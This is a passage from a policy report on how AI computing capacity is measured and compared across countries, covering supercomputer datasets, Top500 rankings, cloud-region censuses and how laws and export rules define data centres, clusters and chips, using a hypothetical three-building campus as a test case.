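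It was hard to confirm even that a system was on a single campus, since public reports seldom describe a site's boundaries. The researchers marked 20 systems as possibly spread over several campuses and 8 as probably so, although their list of exclusions has 36 such entries rather than 28. They also removed machines that were too small, uncertain, possibly duplicated or only planned, which cut the dataset from 825 entries to 470.

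The researchers left out 30,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a slower model designed for China, which DeepSeek probably owns but may keep in several places. An H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, so these chips would have added roughly 2 per cent to China's total. They also left out clusters of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023, because the company hadn't said whether each was on one campus. One such cluster would have added about 2 per cent to the American total. The campus rule therefore has little effect on national shares. Grouping the same chips differently changes the number of machines and the size of the largest, but not their total computing power.

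The size threshold, 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance, can matter more. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. If ten universities had each opened a cluster of 1,500 H100s that March, they would have added nothing to their country's total, whereas one company with the same 15,000 chips on one campus would have added them all. The measure therefore favours countries where a few owners hold most of the chips.

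In practice, Pilz and colleagues counted the chips on a campus that an owner could turn into a training cluster. They included systems whose networks may be too slow for the machines to train a large model together, because an owner can usually replace the network for 10 to 20 per cent of the system's cost.

### Results and coverage

In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. At 16-bit precision, the totals were 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the United States, 1.9 × 10²⁰ for China and 5.6 × 10¹⁹ for the European Union. The American total was 4.8 times China's.

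Pilz and colleagues also give the totals in H100-equivalents, as 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7 for the same hardware. To convert, they divide each chip's speed in the shortest number format it supports, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip with no faster 8-bit mode counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison, and China's recorded machines probably contain more of these chips.

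The dataset contains only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by company and chip. It includes about 43 per cent of Meta's H100s but 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's. It includes 20 to 37 per cent of all H100s and H200s made by the end of 2024, but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and none of the estimated one million H20s. Most of the missing TPUs are probably in the United States and most of the missing H20s in China, so the gaps partly offset each other when the two countries are compared.

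With so little coverage, one machine can change the result. Colossus 1 provides over a fifth of the American total, and without it the American share would be about 70 per cent and China's about 19. Uneven coverage between countries could matter more. If the dataset contained 20 per cent of American capacity but only 10 per cent of China's, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity at 16 bits would be about 2.4. If the percentages were the other way round, it would be about 9.6. The United States is ahead in both cases, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

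Trends are even harder to interpret. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real. They compared their Chinese data with estimates by IDC, a market research firm. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, Chinese capacity grew 3.5-fold in the dataset but only 1.7-fold in IDC's estimates. About half of the apparent growth factor came from finding a larger share of the machines.

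The shift from public to private ownership is better supported. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the recorded performance in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. Public owners usually disclose more about their machines, so the true shift may be larger. However, these shares measure who owns the machines, so computing time that a university rents from a cloud company counts as private.

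Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese systems from the public version of this now retired dataset and rounded their specifications to one significant figure, so outsiders can't check whether a Chinese entry is one campus or several. In the database of data centres that replaced it, Epoch AI counts nearby buildings together even if no network connects them. Anyone who joined the two series to show growth since 2019 would therefore be changing the unit partway through.

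### Data centres by country

The United States has its largest lead when countries are compared by number of data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American total at 5,427, more than ten times that of any other country.

The report uses a count of 5,427 data centres to support the statement that the United States leads in "AI data centers". But Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that at most 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. Even allowing for everything built since then, most of the 5,427 must be smaller facilities, many of them with no accelerators. Stanford HAI's estimate that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents is a better guide to AI capacity because it counts the chips.

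### The Top500 as a measure of AI capacity

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that was new to the list, took first place with 2.198 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), ahead of El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) described the list as "sometimes viewed as a measure of a nation's technological prowess".

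LineShine has only ordinary processors and no accelerators. The organisers also publish results for HPL-MxP, a test that does much of the work with shorter numbers and uses mathematical techniques to reach the same accuracy. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports 16.7 exaflop/s for El Capitan on this test and 7.9 for LineShine, which came fourth. China's best machine is thus a fifth faster than America's on the 64-bit test but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. Two Japanese machines also change places. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has under a third of the 64-bit speed of Fugaku, a government machine without accelerators, but beats it on HPL-MxP by 3.3 exaflop/s to 2.0.

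Entry is voluntary, so the list also omits most of the largest AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues note that running the benchmark takes machine time and engineers away from profitable work, and that Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten from a big American cloud company. Its 8-bit speed implies about 14,700 H100s. If the score rose in proportion to the number of chips, Colossus 1's 200,000 chips would reach about 7.7 exaflop/s, three and a half times LineShine's score. Large machines usually lose some efficiency, but Colossus 1 would very probably have come first even on a test designed for science.

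Voluntary entry makes the number of systems per country especially misleading. In November 2019 China had 227 machines on the TOP500 list and the United States 118, according to CDRinfo, a technology news site. But the American machines were more powerful on average, so the United States had 37.8 per cent of the list's total performance and China 31.9 per cent. By June 2026 China had 30 systems and the United States 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Some old Chinese machines became too slow for the list, but much of the fall must come from owners who stopped reporting.

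The next list, in November 2026, included no other big Chinese system. It had only 27 new entries in total, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). SpaceXAI added hundreds of thousands of processors at one site that year, so a reader who took the list as a record of AI construction would wrongly conclude that building had nearly stopped.

### Cloud regions

Cloud companies let customers choose a region, a group of connected data centres in one area, and publish which chips each region offers. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this information to map AI computing in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023 they listed 187 regions in 39 countries, run by three American and three Chinese companies, and found that 101 offered Nvidia GPUs suitable for AI. China had 27 of these and the United States 22.

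The ranking of countries changes with the type of chip counted. The United States had 18 regions with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and China had 9. Eight American regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, as did one in the Netherlands and none in China. TIME cautioned that this showed only that these companies weren't renting out H100s in China, not that China had none.

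The census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with 50,000, because cloud companies keep the quantities secret. Experts they interviewed generally thought that American regions had more of any given chip, so China's lead in regions probably didn't reflect a lead in computing power. The census also left out Google's TPUs, companies' private clusters and scientific supercomputers. Finland had no GPU region, although it hosts LUMI, a research supercomputer with thousands of AMD accelerators that ranks ninth in the world at mixed precision.

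The researchers later extended the census to nine companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, in 33 countries. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) reported an earlier version of the result as "Only 32 countries have AI data centers". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also referred to data centres in 32 countries and added that more than 150 countries "have none at all". The census shows only that the companies surveyed run no region with accelerators in those countries. The countries may still have a national supercomputer, a private cluster or a local cloud company with AI chips.

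The OECD takes the same approach in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, which sorts economies by the kind of AI computing that public clouds offer there. This helps identify where local developers can rent suitable chips nearby, but it doesn't measure how many chips a country has.

### China's categories

Official Chinese statistics divide computing power by purpose into general computing (ordinary servers), intelligent computing (AI accelerators) and supercomputing (machines for science and engineering). A total of all three includes ordinary servers, which American AI figures leave out. The intelligent computing figure alone may omit accelerators in scientific machines, although Pilz and colleagues count those machines as AI supercomputers if they are powerful enough. None of the categories shows which machines can work together on one job.

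Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese computing zones with several separate campuses sometimes publish a single total. If a researcher records such a zone as one machine, China appears to have a larger cluster than it does. Leaving the zone out makes China's total too low.

Other Chinese sources report the number of server racks, but racks can hold very different numbers of GPUs. At Meta, a thousand H100 racks hold 16,000 GPUs, while a thousand Blackwell racks hold 36,000 faster ones, or 12,000 if the thousand includes racks that contain only cooling equipment. Announcements also often omit the numerical precision, so a claim of 1 exaflop/s could describe about 15,000 H100s at 32 bits without their matrix units, or 1,000 at 16 bits with them.

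### Three countries under each measure

The following table compares the United States, China and Germany, using the sources above.

| Measure | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres of all kinds | 5,427 | under 543 | under 543 |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| Cloud regions with H100s, October 2023 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Top500 systems, November 2019 | 118 | 227 | 16 |
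| Top500 systems, June 2026 | 162 | 30 | 41 |
| Fastest listed machine at 64 bits, June 2026 (exaflop/s) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Fastest listed machine at mixed precision, June 2026 (exaflop/s) | 16.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| AI supercomputers at 16 bits, March 2025 (FLOP/s) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | under 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |

China leads in three rows and the United States in the other five. Germany has more Top500 systems than China and matches it at mixed precision, yet the whole European Union has less than a third of China's recorded AI performance. The rows have different dates, but that doesn't explain all the reversals, because the two rows on cloud regions come from one census and the two on the fastest machines come from one edition of the list.

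The American lead is clearest in the rows closest to AI training, which cover H100s, mixed precision and 16-bit performance. Even these rows can be misleading about the capacity to run finished models. According to Pilz and colleagues, the H20 is about as good as the H100 for some of this work, despite its much lower FLOP/s, because it has fast memory. A comparison in FLOP/s may therefore understate how many users Chinese companies can serve.

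Some rankings also count planned machines alongside working ones. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, ranks the United Arab Emirates second globally, with over 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. That would make each chip as powerful as more than 120 H100s. The total also exceeds Stanford HAI's later estimate for the entire world. It probably includes huge sites that their owners had only announced. In the 2023 census of cloud regions, the country had no region with GPUs.

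### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The 75 per cent figure measures where machines are located. In their summary for Epoch AI, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues write both that the United States "hosts" 75 per cent of AI supercomputers and that it owns about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset, though they caution that location doesn't determine who uses a machine. The Japanese bank MUFG made a broader claim in *The AI Weekly* (2026), telling investors that the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and labelling the data as estimates for 2025–26. MUFG thus presented the share of machines located in the United States, from a sample covering at most a fifth of world capacity in March 2025, as the current share of worldwide compute that the country controls.

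Ownership has to be counted separately from location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever they are installed. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database to put China's share at about 11 per cent, measured in gigawatts.

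The 11 per cent figure measures power rather than FLOP/s and ownership rather than location, and it leaves out smuggled chips, so it doesn't show that China's share has fallen from 15 per cent. Chinese accelerators also use more electricity for the same work, as Huawei's Horinger site illustrates, so China's share of computing is probably lower than its share of power.

Foreign control of data centres is most common outside the two leading countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18 per cent of them and Chinese companies 8 per cent, a ratio of about two to one. Weighted by investment, which the paper uses as a rough stand-in for computing capacity, the shares are 48 and 5 per cent, or nearly ten to one.

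The true shares could be higher, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which account for 36 per cent of the investment. They also expect their figures to understate China's role, because public data there are scarce. A government that builds data centres to gain independence may still find that an American company, subject to American law, runs the most valuable ones.

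Chip users are harder to count than chip locations or owners. If an American cloud company installs 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a new database that estimates each country's chips from customs records and domestic production, which would also place these chips in Malaysia. The Chinese developer would be training the model but would appear only in the cloud company's customer records.

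## What happens when a legal definition mixes the units

Confusing the units in a statistic gives a misleading ranking, but in a law it can make the wrong company file a report, pay for a substation or apply for a licence, while the company lawmakers meant to cover avoids the requirement. Mixing the units is not always a mistake, because simpler wording is sometimes easier to enforce.

### One campus under ten rules

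Suppose a company opens a new campus of three identical buildings. Each holds 40,000 H100s and uses 60 megawatts of IT power, or 72 to 84 megawatts with cooling. Links of 400 Gbit/s connect the buildings. The company owns the buildings and the chips, buys all the electricity, and rents two buildings to one AI developer and the third to another. At 16-bit precision, one building can perform 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and the whole campus 1.2 × 10²⁰.

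The following table shows what ten of the rules and proposals described so far would cover if they applied to this campus. Several never took effect or are no longer in force.

| Rule | What it covers | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Three buildings or one campus | Whether "data centre" means one structure or a group |
| Trump's 2025 permitting order | The campus | Over 100 megawatts of new load at one "facility" |
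| Ratepayer Protection Act | The campus | One "customer" at "a single site or campus" |
| Beyer-Barragán reporting bill | Each building, and the campus | Over 50 megawatts |
| Biden's 2025 order ("frontier AI data center") | The campus, and possibly each building | "Reasonable time frame" |
| Export-control supercomputer | Part of one building | A volume of 41,600 cubic feet |
| Biden's 2023 order | The campus or nothing | "Single datacenter" |
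| Commerce's 2024 proposal | The campus | "Transitively connected" |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Any three servers | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| EU AI Act | Neither | 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run |

The two American electricity rules cover the whole campus, but the result also depends on how the electricity purchases and construction are divided. If each tenant bought its own electricity, the tenant with two buildings would be a large-load customer, with a demand of 144 to 168 megawatts, and the other tenant would not. Under Trump's order, a company that built the campus as three separate projects would add less than 100 megawatts each time, so no project would qualify for faster permits. A developer who wants the permits would therefore present the campus as one facility, while one who wants to avoid grid charges would prefer three customers.

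Under Biden's 2023 order, the company has a reportable cluster if "datacenter" means a campus, but has nothing to report if it means a building, because each building stays below 10²⁰ operations per second even at 8 bits.

Commerce's proposal had no such condition, so the fast links make the campus one cluster. If the owner unplugged the links between the two tenants, the larger tenant would have a cluster of 80,000 chips. These perform 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits and 1.6 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits, so they would be reportable only if officials counted 8-bit operations. If the owner instead separated the tenants by software and left the cables in place, all 120,000 chips would still count as one cluster, although neither tenant could use them all.

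The supercomputer definition covers a smaller share of the campus than any other definition except the draft treaty's. The volume it specifies has room for 400 racks holding 6,400 of these H100s, which perform about 430 petaflops at 64 bits. The threshold is 100 petaflops, so a sixth of one building is more than enough to meet it.

### A facility defined by what a cluster could do

Biden's 2025 order used the term "frontier AI data center" for a place, but the test concerns the machines inside. A site could qualify by matching, within a reasonable time, the state of the art in either a model's performance or the computing used to develop it, so it could meet one standard but not the other.

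At 40 per cent utilisation, one building on the invented campus could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. By October 2025 the largest training run was about five times that size, which would take one building a year and the whole campus four months. A building that clearly met the computing test when 10²⁶ FLOP was the state of the art could therefore have failed it later, even though its equipment had not changed, depending on whether a year is a "reasonable time frame".

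The performance test can include far smaller sites. DeepSeek reports that V3, trained on only 2,048 H800 GPUs, performed nearly as well as the leading American models. If so, a hall that needed less than 3 megawatts for its servers qualified as a frontier AI data centre in late 2024.

The definition also handles multi-site training badly. A data centre under the order "operates persistently in a fixed location", so Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would be two data centres, however closely they worked together. If each has to be able to produce a leading model alone, the definition could leave out several medium-sized sites that jointly train one. But the order requires only that a site be "capable of being used to develop" such a model, and any hall that contributed to the run could meet that wording, even if it supplied a hundredth of the computing.

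The mixture was probably deliberate, and it did little harm in this order. The government wanted to lease federal land to companies that would build leading AI sites. Officials could compare the applicants, who had a strong incentive to explain what their machines could do. Because the test moved with the technology, officials also didn't have to update a number every year.

The same words would work poorly in a law with penalties. An owner would have to predict how good its competitors' models would be when the site opened, and might not know how much computing those competitors had used. It could also leave the category simply because a competitor trained a larger model.

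### A cluster defined by its building

The 2023 order mixed the units the opposite way. It covered clusters, but only those whose machines were all in a single data centre. This definition fit some of the largest clusters of the time, including Meta's two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each of which the company had designed for one building. It also meant that every cluster covered had an address, which the order required owners to report.

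The condition was already out of date for Google, which trained its first Gemini model at several sites and released it less than two months after the order. It could also have missed Meta's later five-building cluster. The rule was most likely to miss companies whose clusters had outgrown a single building, which were among the companies it was meant to find.

Reading "datacenter" as a campus would bring Meta's machine back under the definition, but it would create the opposite error on the hypothetical campus. The two tenants' machines would form one reportable cluster because the owner had connected the buildings, even if the tenants were competitors who never shared a job. The government would be told of a machine with 120,000 chips when the largest one in practical use had 80,000.

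The co-location condition was a defensible simplification in a temporary definition, but it would have been an error in a permanent rule. Commerce left it out of the text it published in the Federal Register less than a year later. Because Commerce didn't replace it with another way to decide where a cluster ends, its proposal could be read as treating a company's whole network as one cluster.

### A chip defined by the building it is meant for

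An export rule has to classify a chip before the buyer installs it anywhere. Since October 2023, American rules have done this partly by the kind of building the chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set stricter conditions for chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" than for others with the same performance. For sales to China, the rule worked as follows when the bureau issued it:

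| Chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice |
| TPP from 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Not covered |
| TPP from 1,600 to 4,800, somewhat lower density | Advance notice | Not covered |

In the last row, the density had to be at least 3.2, or at least 1.6 if the chip's TPP was 2,400 or more. An exporter who gave advance notice waited up to 25 days, and the bureau could demand a licence application during that time.

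The bureau wanted to keep the rule from covering more and more consumer chips as they became faster. Based on the estimate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, each gaming GPU has a TPP of about 5,200. At that TPP, the rule required a licence for a data centre chip but only advance notice for a gaming card.

The distinction exempts some useful hardware. A buyer could install 10,000 gaming cards in one hall, each scoring just under 4,800. Together they would have the TPP of about 3,000 H100s, and none would need a licence under this rule, though they would be harder to link for training. A broadcaster that bought a few data centre chips to process video, however, would face the same paperwork as an AI developer. The bureau evidently accepted these errors because it can't track where each chip is installed and most people who buy gaming cards use them for games.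 It also asked the public how to draw the line more precisely.

Part of the test depends on how the seller markets its product. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters giving advance notice to include a data sheet or another document showing whether the chip was designed or marketed for data centres or consumers. Design is the more useful criterion because a company can change its marketing more easily than it can redesign a chip.

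Companies also wanted to know what counted as a data centre. In *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, pointed out that data centres vary in size, power and structure. It asked the bureau to name the applications or data centres it was concerned about, and to tie "use in data centers" to the chip's specifications.

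The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) proposed defining a data centre as a facility that provides "shared access to applications and data" through complex networks, computing and storage. It hoped this would separate data centres that train AI for many tenants from the scattered equipment that runs finished models. The wording doesn't do that, because it covers a hall of e-mail servers and might exclude a developer's private training cluster.

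The association also suggested that the bureau consider technical limits like those in the supercomputer definition, which specifies a total computing capacity and a volume. Such limits would describe the dangerous installation better, but a chip maker has to classify its product before it knows how many chips the customer will buy or how densely the customer will pack them. The council's idea of using the chip's own specifications avoids that problem, but if those specifications are enough to classify the chip, the rule no longer needs to mention data centres.

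The Bureau of Industry and Security later relied more on facts that a manufacturer can check. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained that designers might misstate a chip's performance and that contracts could prevent the factory from examining the design. The bureau had previously told factories to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

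The rule therefore relied on the manufacturing process, which the factory knows, and the number of transistors, which the factory and the packaging company can work out together. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, these companies had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled and marketed for data centres. A statement from an approved designer was one way to overcome the presumption. The rule kept the phrase about data centres, but the seller's description no longer decided whether it applied.

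Mentioning data centres can also make it unclear which company a rule protects. In 2026 the bureau confirmed that its licence requirement applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but said that "bona fide data center operators" complying with the export rules did not have to stop using their advanced chips for now, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). On the invented campus, the operator might be the owner, or it might be each tenant that ran its own machines. If one tenant were Chinese, whether it benefited from the assurance could depend on who counted as the operator.

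### A place defined by a number of chips

The European Union plans to support "AI gigafactories", large sites for training and running AI models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory as a "large-scale facility" that can handle very large models from development to widespread use. Its definitions also allow a gigafactory to have several locations in one or more countries, so a "facility" can be a single site or a project spread over several countries.

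The size requirement is based on the number of chips. Under the regulation's preamble, a gigafactory is expected to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful "AI factories", the smaller AI supercomputing centres that the EU already supports. An earlier text from the European Parliament (2025) said that the best AI factories would have up to 25,000 processors, but the adopted version gives no number. If the EU opened a much larger AI factory, the size expected of a gigafactory would also increase.

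Bidders needed a fixed figure, and EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, gave one in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It starts from JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, which has an estimated 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000. The call sets the minimum at 75,000 for a moderate gigafactory and 100,000 for a larger one.

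The hypothetical campus, with 120,000 H100s, is big enough for either category. If the company put its three buildings in three different cities, the project would not qualify, because at least one site must reach the full minimum alone and each would have only 40,000 chips. This rule makes sense if the aim is to give Europe a machine that can train a very large model without long-distance links. But it also excludes a group of sites that could train the same model together, even though the call requires the sites of a gigafactory to work as "an integrated technical entity".

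A chip count can also include too many sites. The regulation's definition mentions high-capacity networking but sets no minimum bandwidth, and under the call, gigafactories are meant to serve many customers at once. A site could have 100,000 H100-equivalents that its operator usually divides among hundreds of small jobs. Including such a site would be a flaw in a rule meant to find the largest training runs, but it is partly the purpose here, because the EU wants to buy computing time for researchers, companies and public authorities.

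The unit is easy to misreport. Agence Europe describes the larger category as requiring 100,000 "high-performance processors", including at least 40,000 in the first phase. The requirement in the call is actually in H100-equivalents, and bidders are expected to use newer chips. By the conversion that Epoch AI uses for Colossus 2, about 40,000 Blackwell processors would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents, so Agence Europe's readers could expect two and a half times as many chips as the winner would have to install.

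Large sums depend on these definitions. Agence Europe reports that each of up to three larger projects could receive €200 million from the EU in the first phase and €800 million in the second. Bids for the larger projects were due on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU has given bidders in the other category until 4 February 2027. One building on the invented campus would meet the larger category's minimum for the first phase but not for the second.

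### Separate definitions for separate purposes

The most direct remedy is to use a separate term for each unit. An energy law can define a site by its land and grid connection, an AI law can define a cluster by the machines that an operator can assign to one job, and an export rule can define a chip by its performance. For the invented campus, a government would then record one site with 180 megawatts of IT power and two tenants. It would record one cluster of 120,000 chips if the operator can run a job on all of them, or clusters of 80,000 and 40,000 if software or missing cables prevent joint jobs.

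This creates extra work for companies. Commerce estimated that its proposed survey on models and clusters would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to answer, each would spend about 330 hours. That is manageable, but separate forms for energy, security and exports would multiply the work. Officials would also need a shared identification number for each site and cluster to match one agency's reports with another's.

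More definitions also make the law harder to follow. One company told the bureau that only a small group of experts could fully understand its 2022 chip rules, and that others would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified some of the text. Splitting a term is worthwhile when the two meanings lead to different decisions. An energy regulator that only needs a figure in megawatts, for example, doesn't need a definition of a cluster.

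### Adding up sites under common control

Rules that add together a company's sites prevent it from escaping a threshold by splitting one site into several. The AI Diffusion rule did this for approved companies. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations, a company had to count the chips of all its parent companies and subsidiaries when it calculated what share of its computing power was abroad. This method suited a limit on a company's total holdings because the limit did not depend on whether the chips could work together.

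In a rule about clusters, the same method would combine machines on different continents that have never worked on the same job. The total would also depend on who bought the hardware. The invented campus has one owner, so its chips add up to 120,000. If each tenant had bought its own chips, the totals would be 80,000 and 40,000, even though the cables between the buildings would be the same. A cluster rule should therefore require both common control and the ability to work on one job, and it has to specify whether control means owning the chips or deciding what runs on them.

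Someone then has to establish who controls whom. The US-China Business Council complained that detailed ownership information about private companies is generally not public. In the gigafactory tender, EuroHPC JU devotes about 18 pages of forms and guidance to finding out who controls a bidder. A government can ask this of a few companies that want public money, but it would be a heavy demand on every company that rents a few racks.

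### Stating the precision

A threshold of "10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, without sparsity" would settle several of the disputes in this example. The larger tenant's 80,000 chips would fall below it, and the connected campus would exceed it. Changing "16" to "8" would put the tenant above it as well. Specifying either precision is better than leaving it out, because the owner can then use a data sheet to work out which side of the threshold the chips fall on.

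The drawback of specifying one format is that someone has to amend the rule when developers or chip makers move to another. TPP isn't tied to one format, but it needs detailed instructions of its own. The bureau adopted it in 2023 after companies complained that they could calculate the earlier measure in several ways.

Two months later, the bureau still had to explain how to measure a chip's area for the density test. It said companies should include memory built into the logic chip, leave out separate high-bandwidth memory, and count every layer when logic chips are stacked. EuroHPC JU provides a benchmark method for converting other accelerators into H100-equivalents. This makes comparisons between different designs fairer, but it also adds another calculation that bidders can dispute.

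### Updating thresholds on a schedule

Biden's 2023 order told Commerce to update its thresholds as necessary, without setting a date. A law could instead require a yearly review, with a published threshold and effective date. Like the "frontier AI data center" test, this would keep the definition from becoming outdated, but owners wouldn't have to guess what the state of the art is.

How a threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. Commerce expected its revisions to limit the number of additional companies that would have to report, which implies raising the threshold as machines grow. That is reasonable if the government wants to know who is at the frontier. It makes less sense if the government is worried about a particular ability, such as help with making biological weapons, because a model with that ability doesn't become safer when larger ones exist. Developers also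 learn to reach the same ability with less computing, so the threshold might have to fall. A limit that protects a substation should stay the same however the chips change.

Frequent changes make planning harder, since a company may sign a power contract years before its site opens. The law could apply the threshold in force when the company received its permit, but older sites would then follow outdated rules for years. The US-China Business Council wanted the separate controls on chip-making equipment adjusted regularly, because a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary products as technology advances.

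Announcing a change to export rules in advance also gives buyers time to stock up. The bureau said that delaying its October 2022 rules by six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. A reporting duty carries less of this risk because it can also apply to clusters that companies built before the threshold changed.
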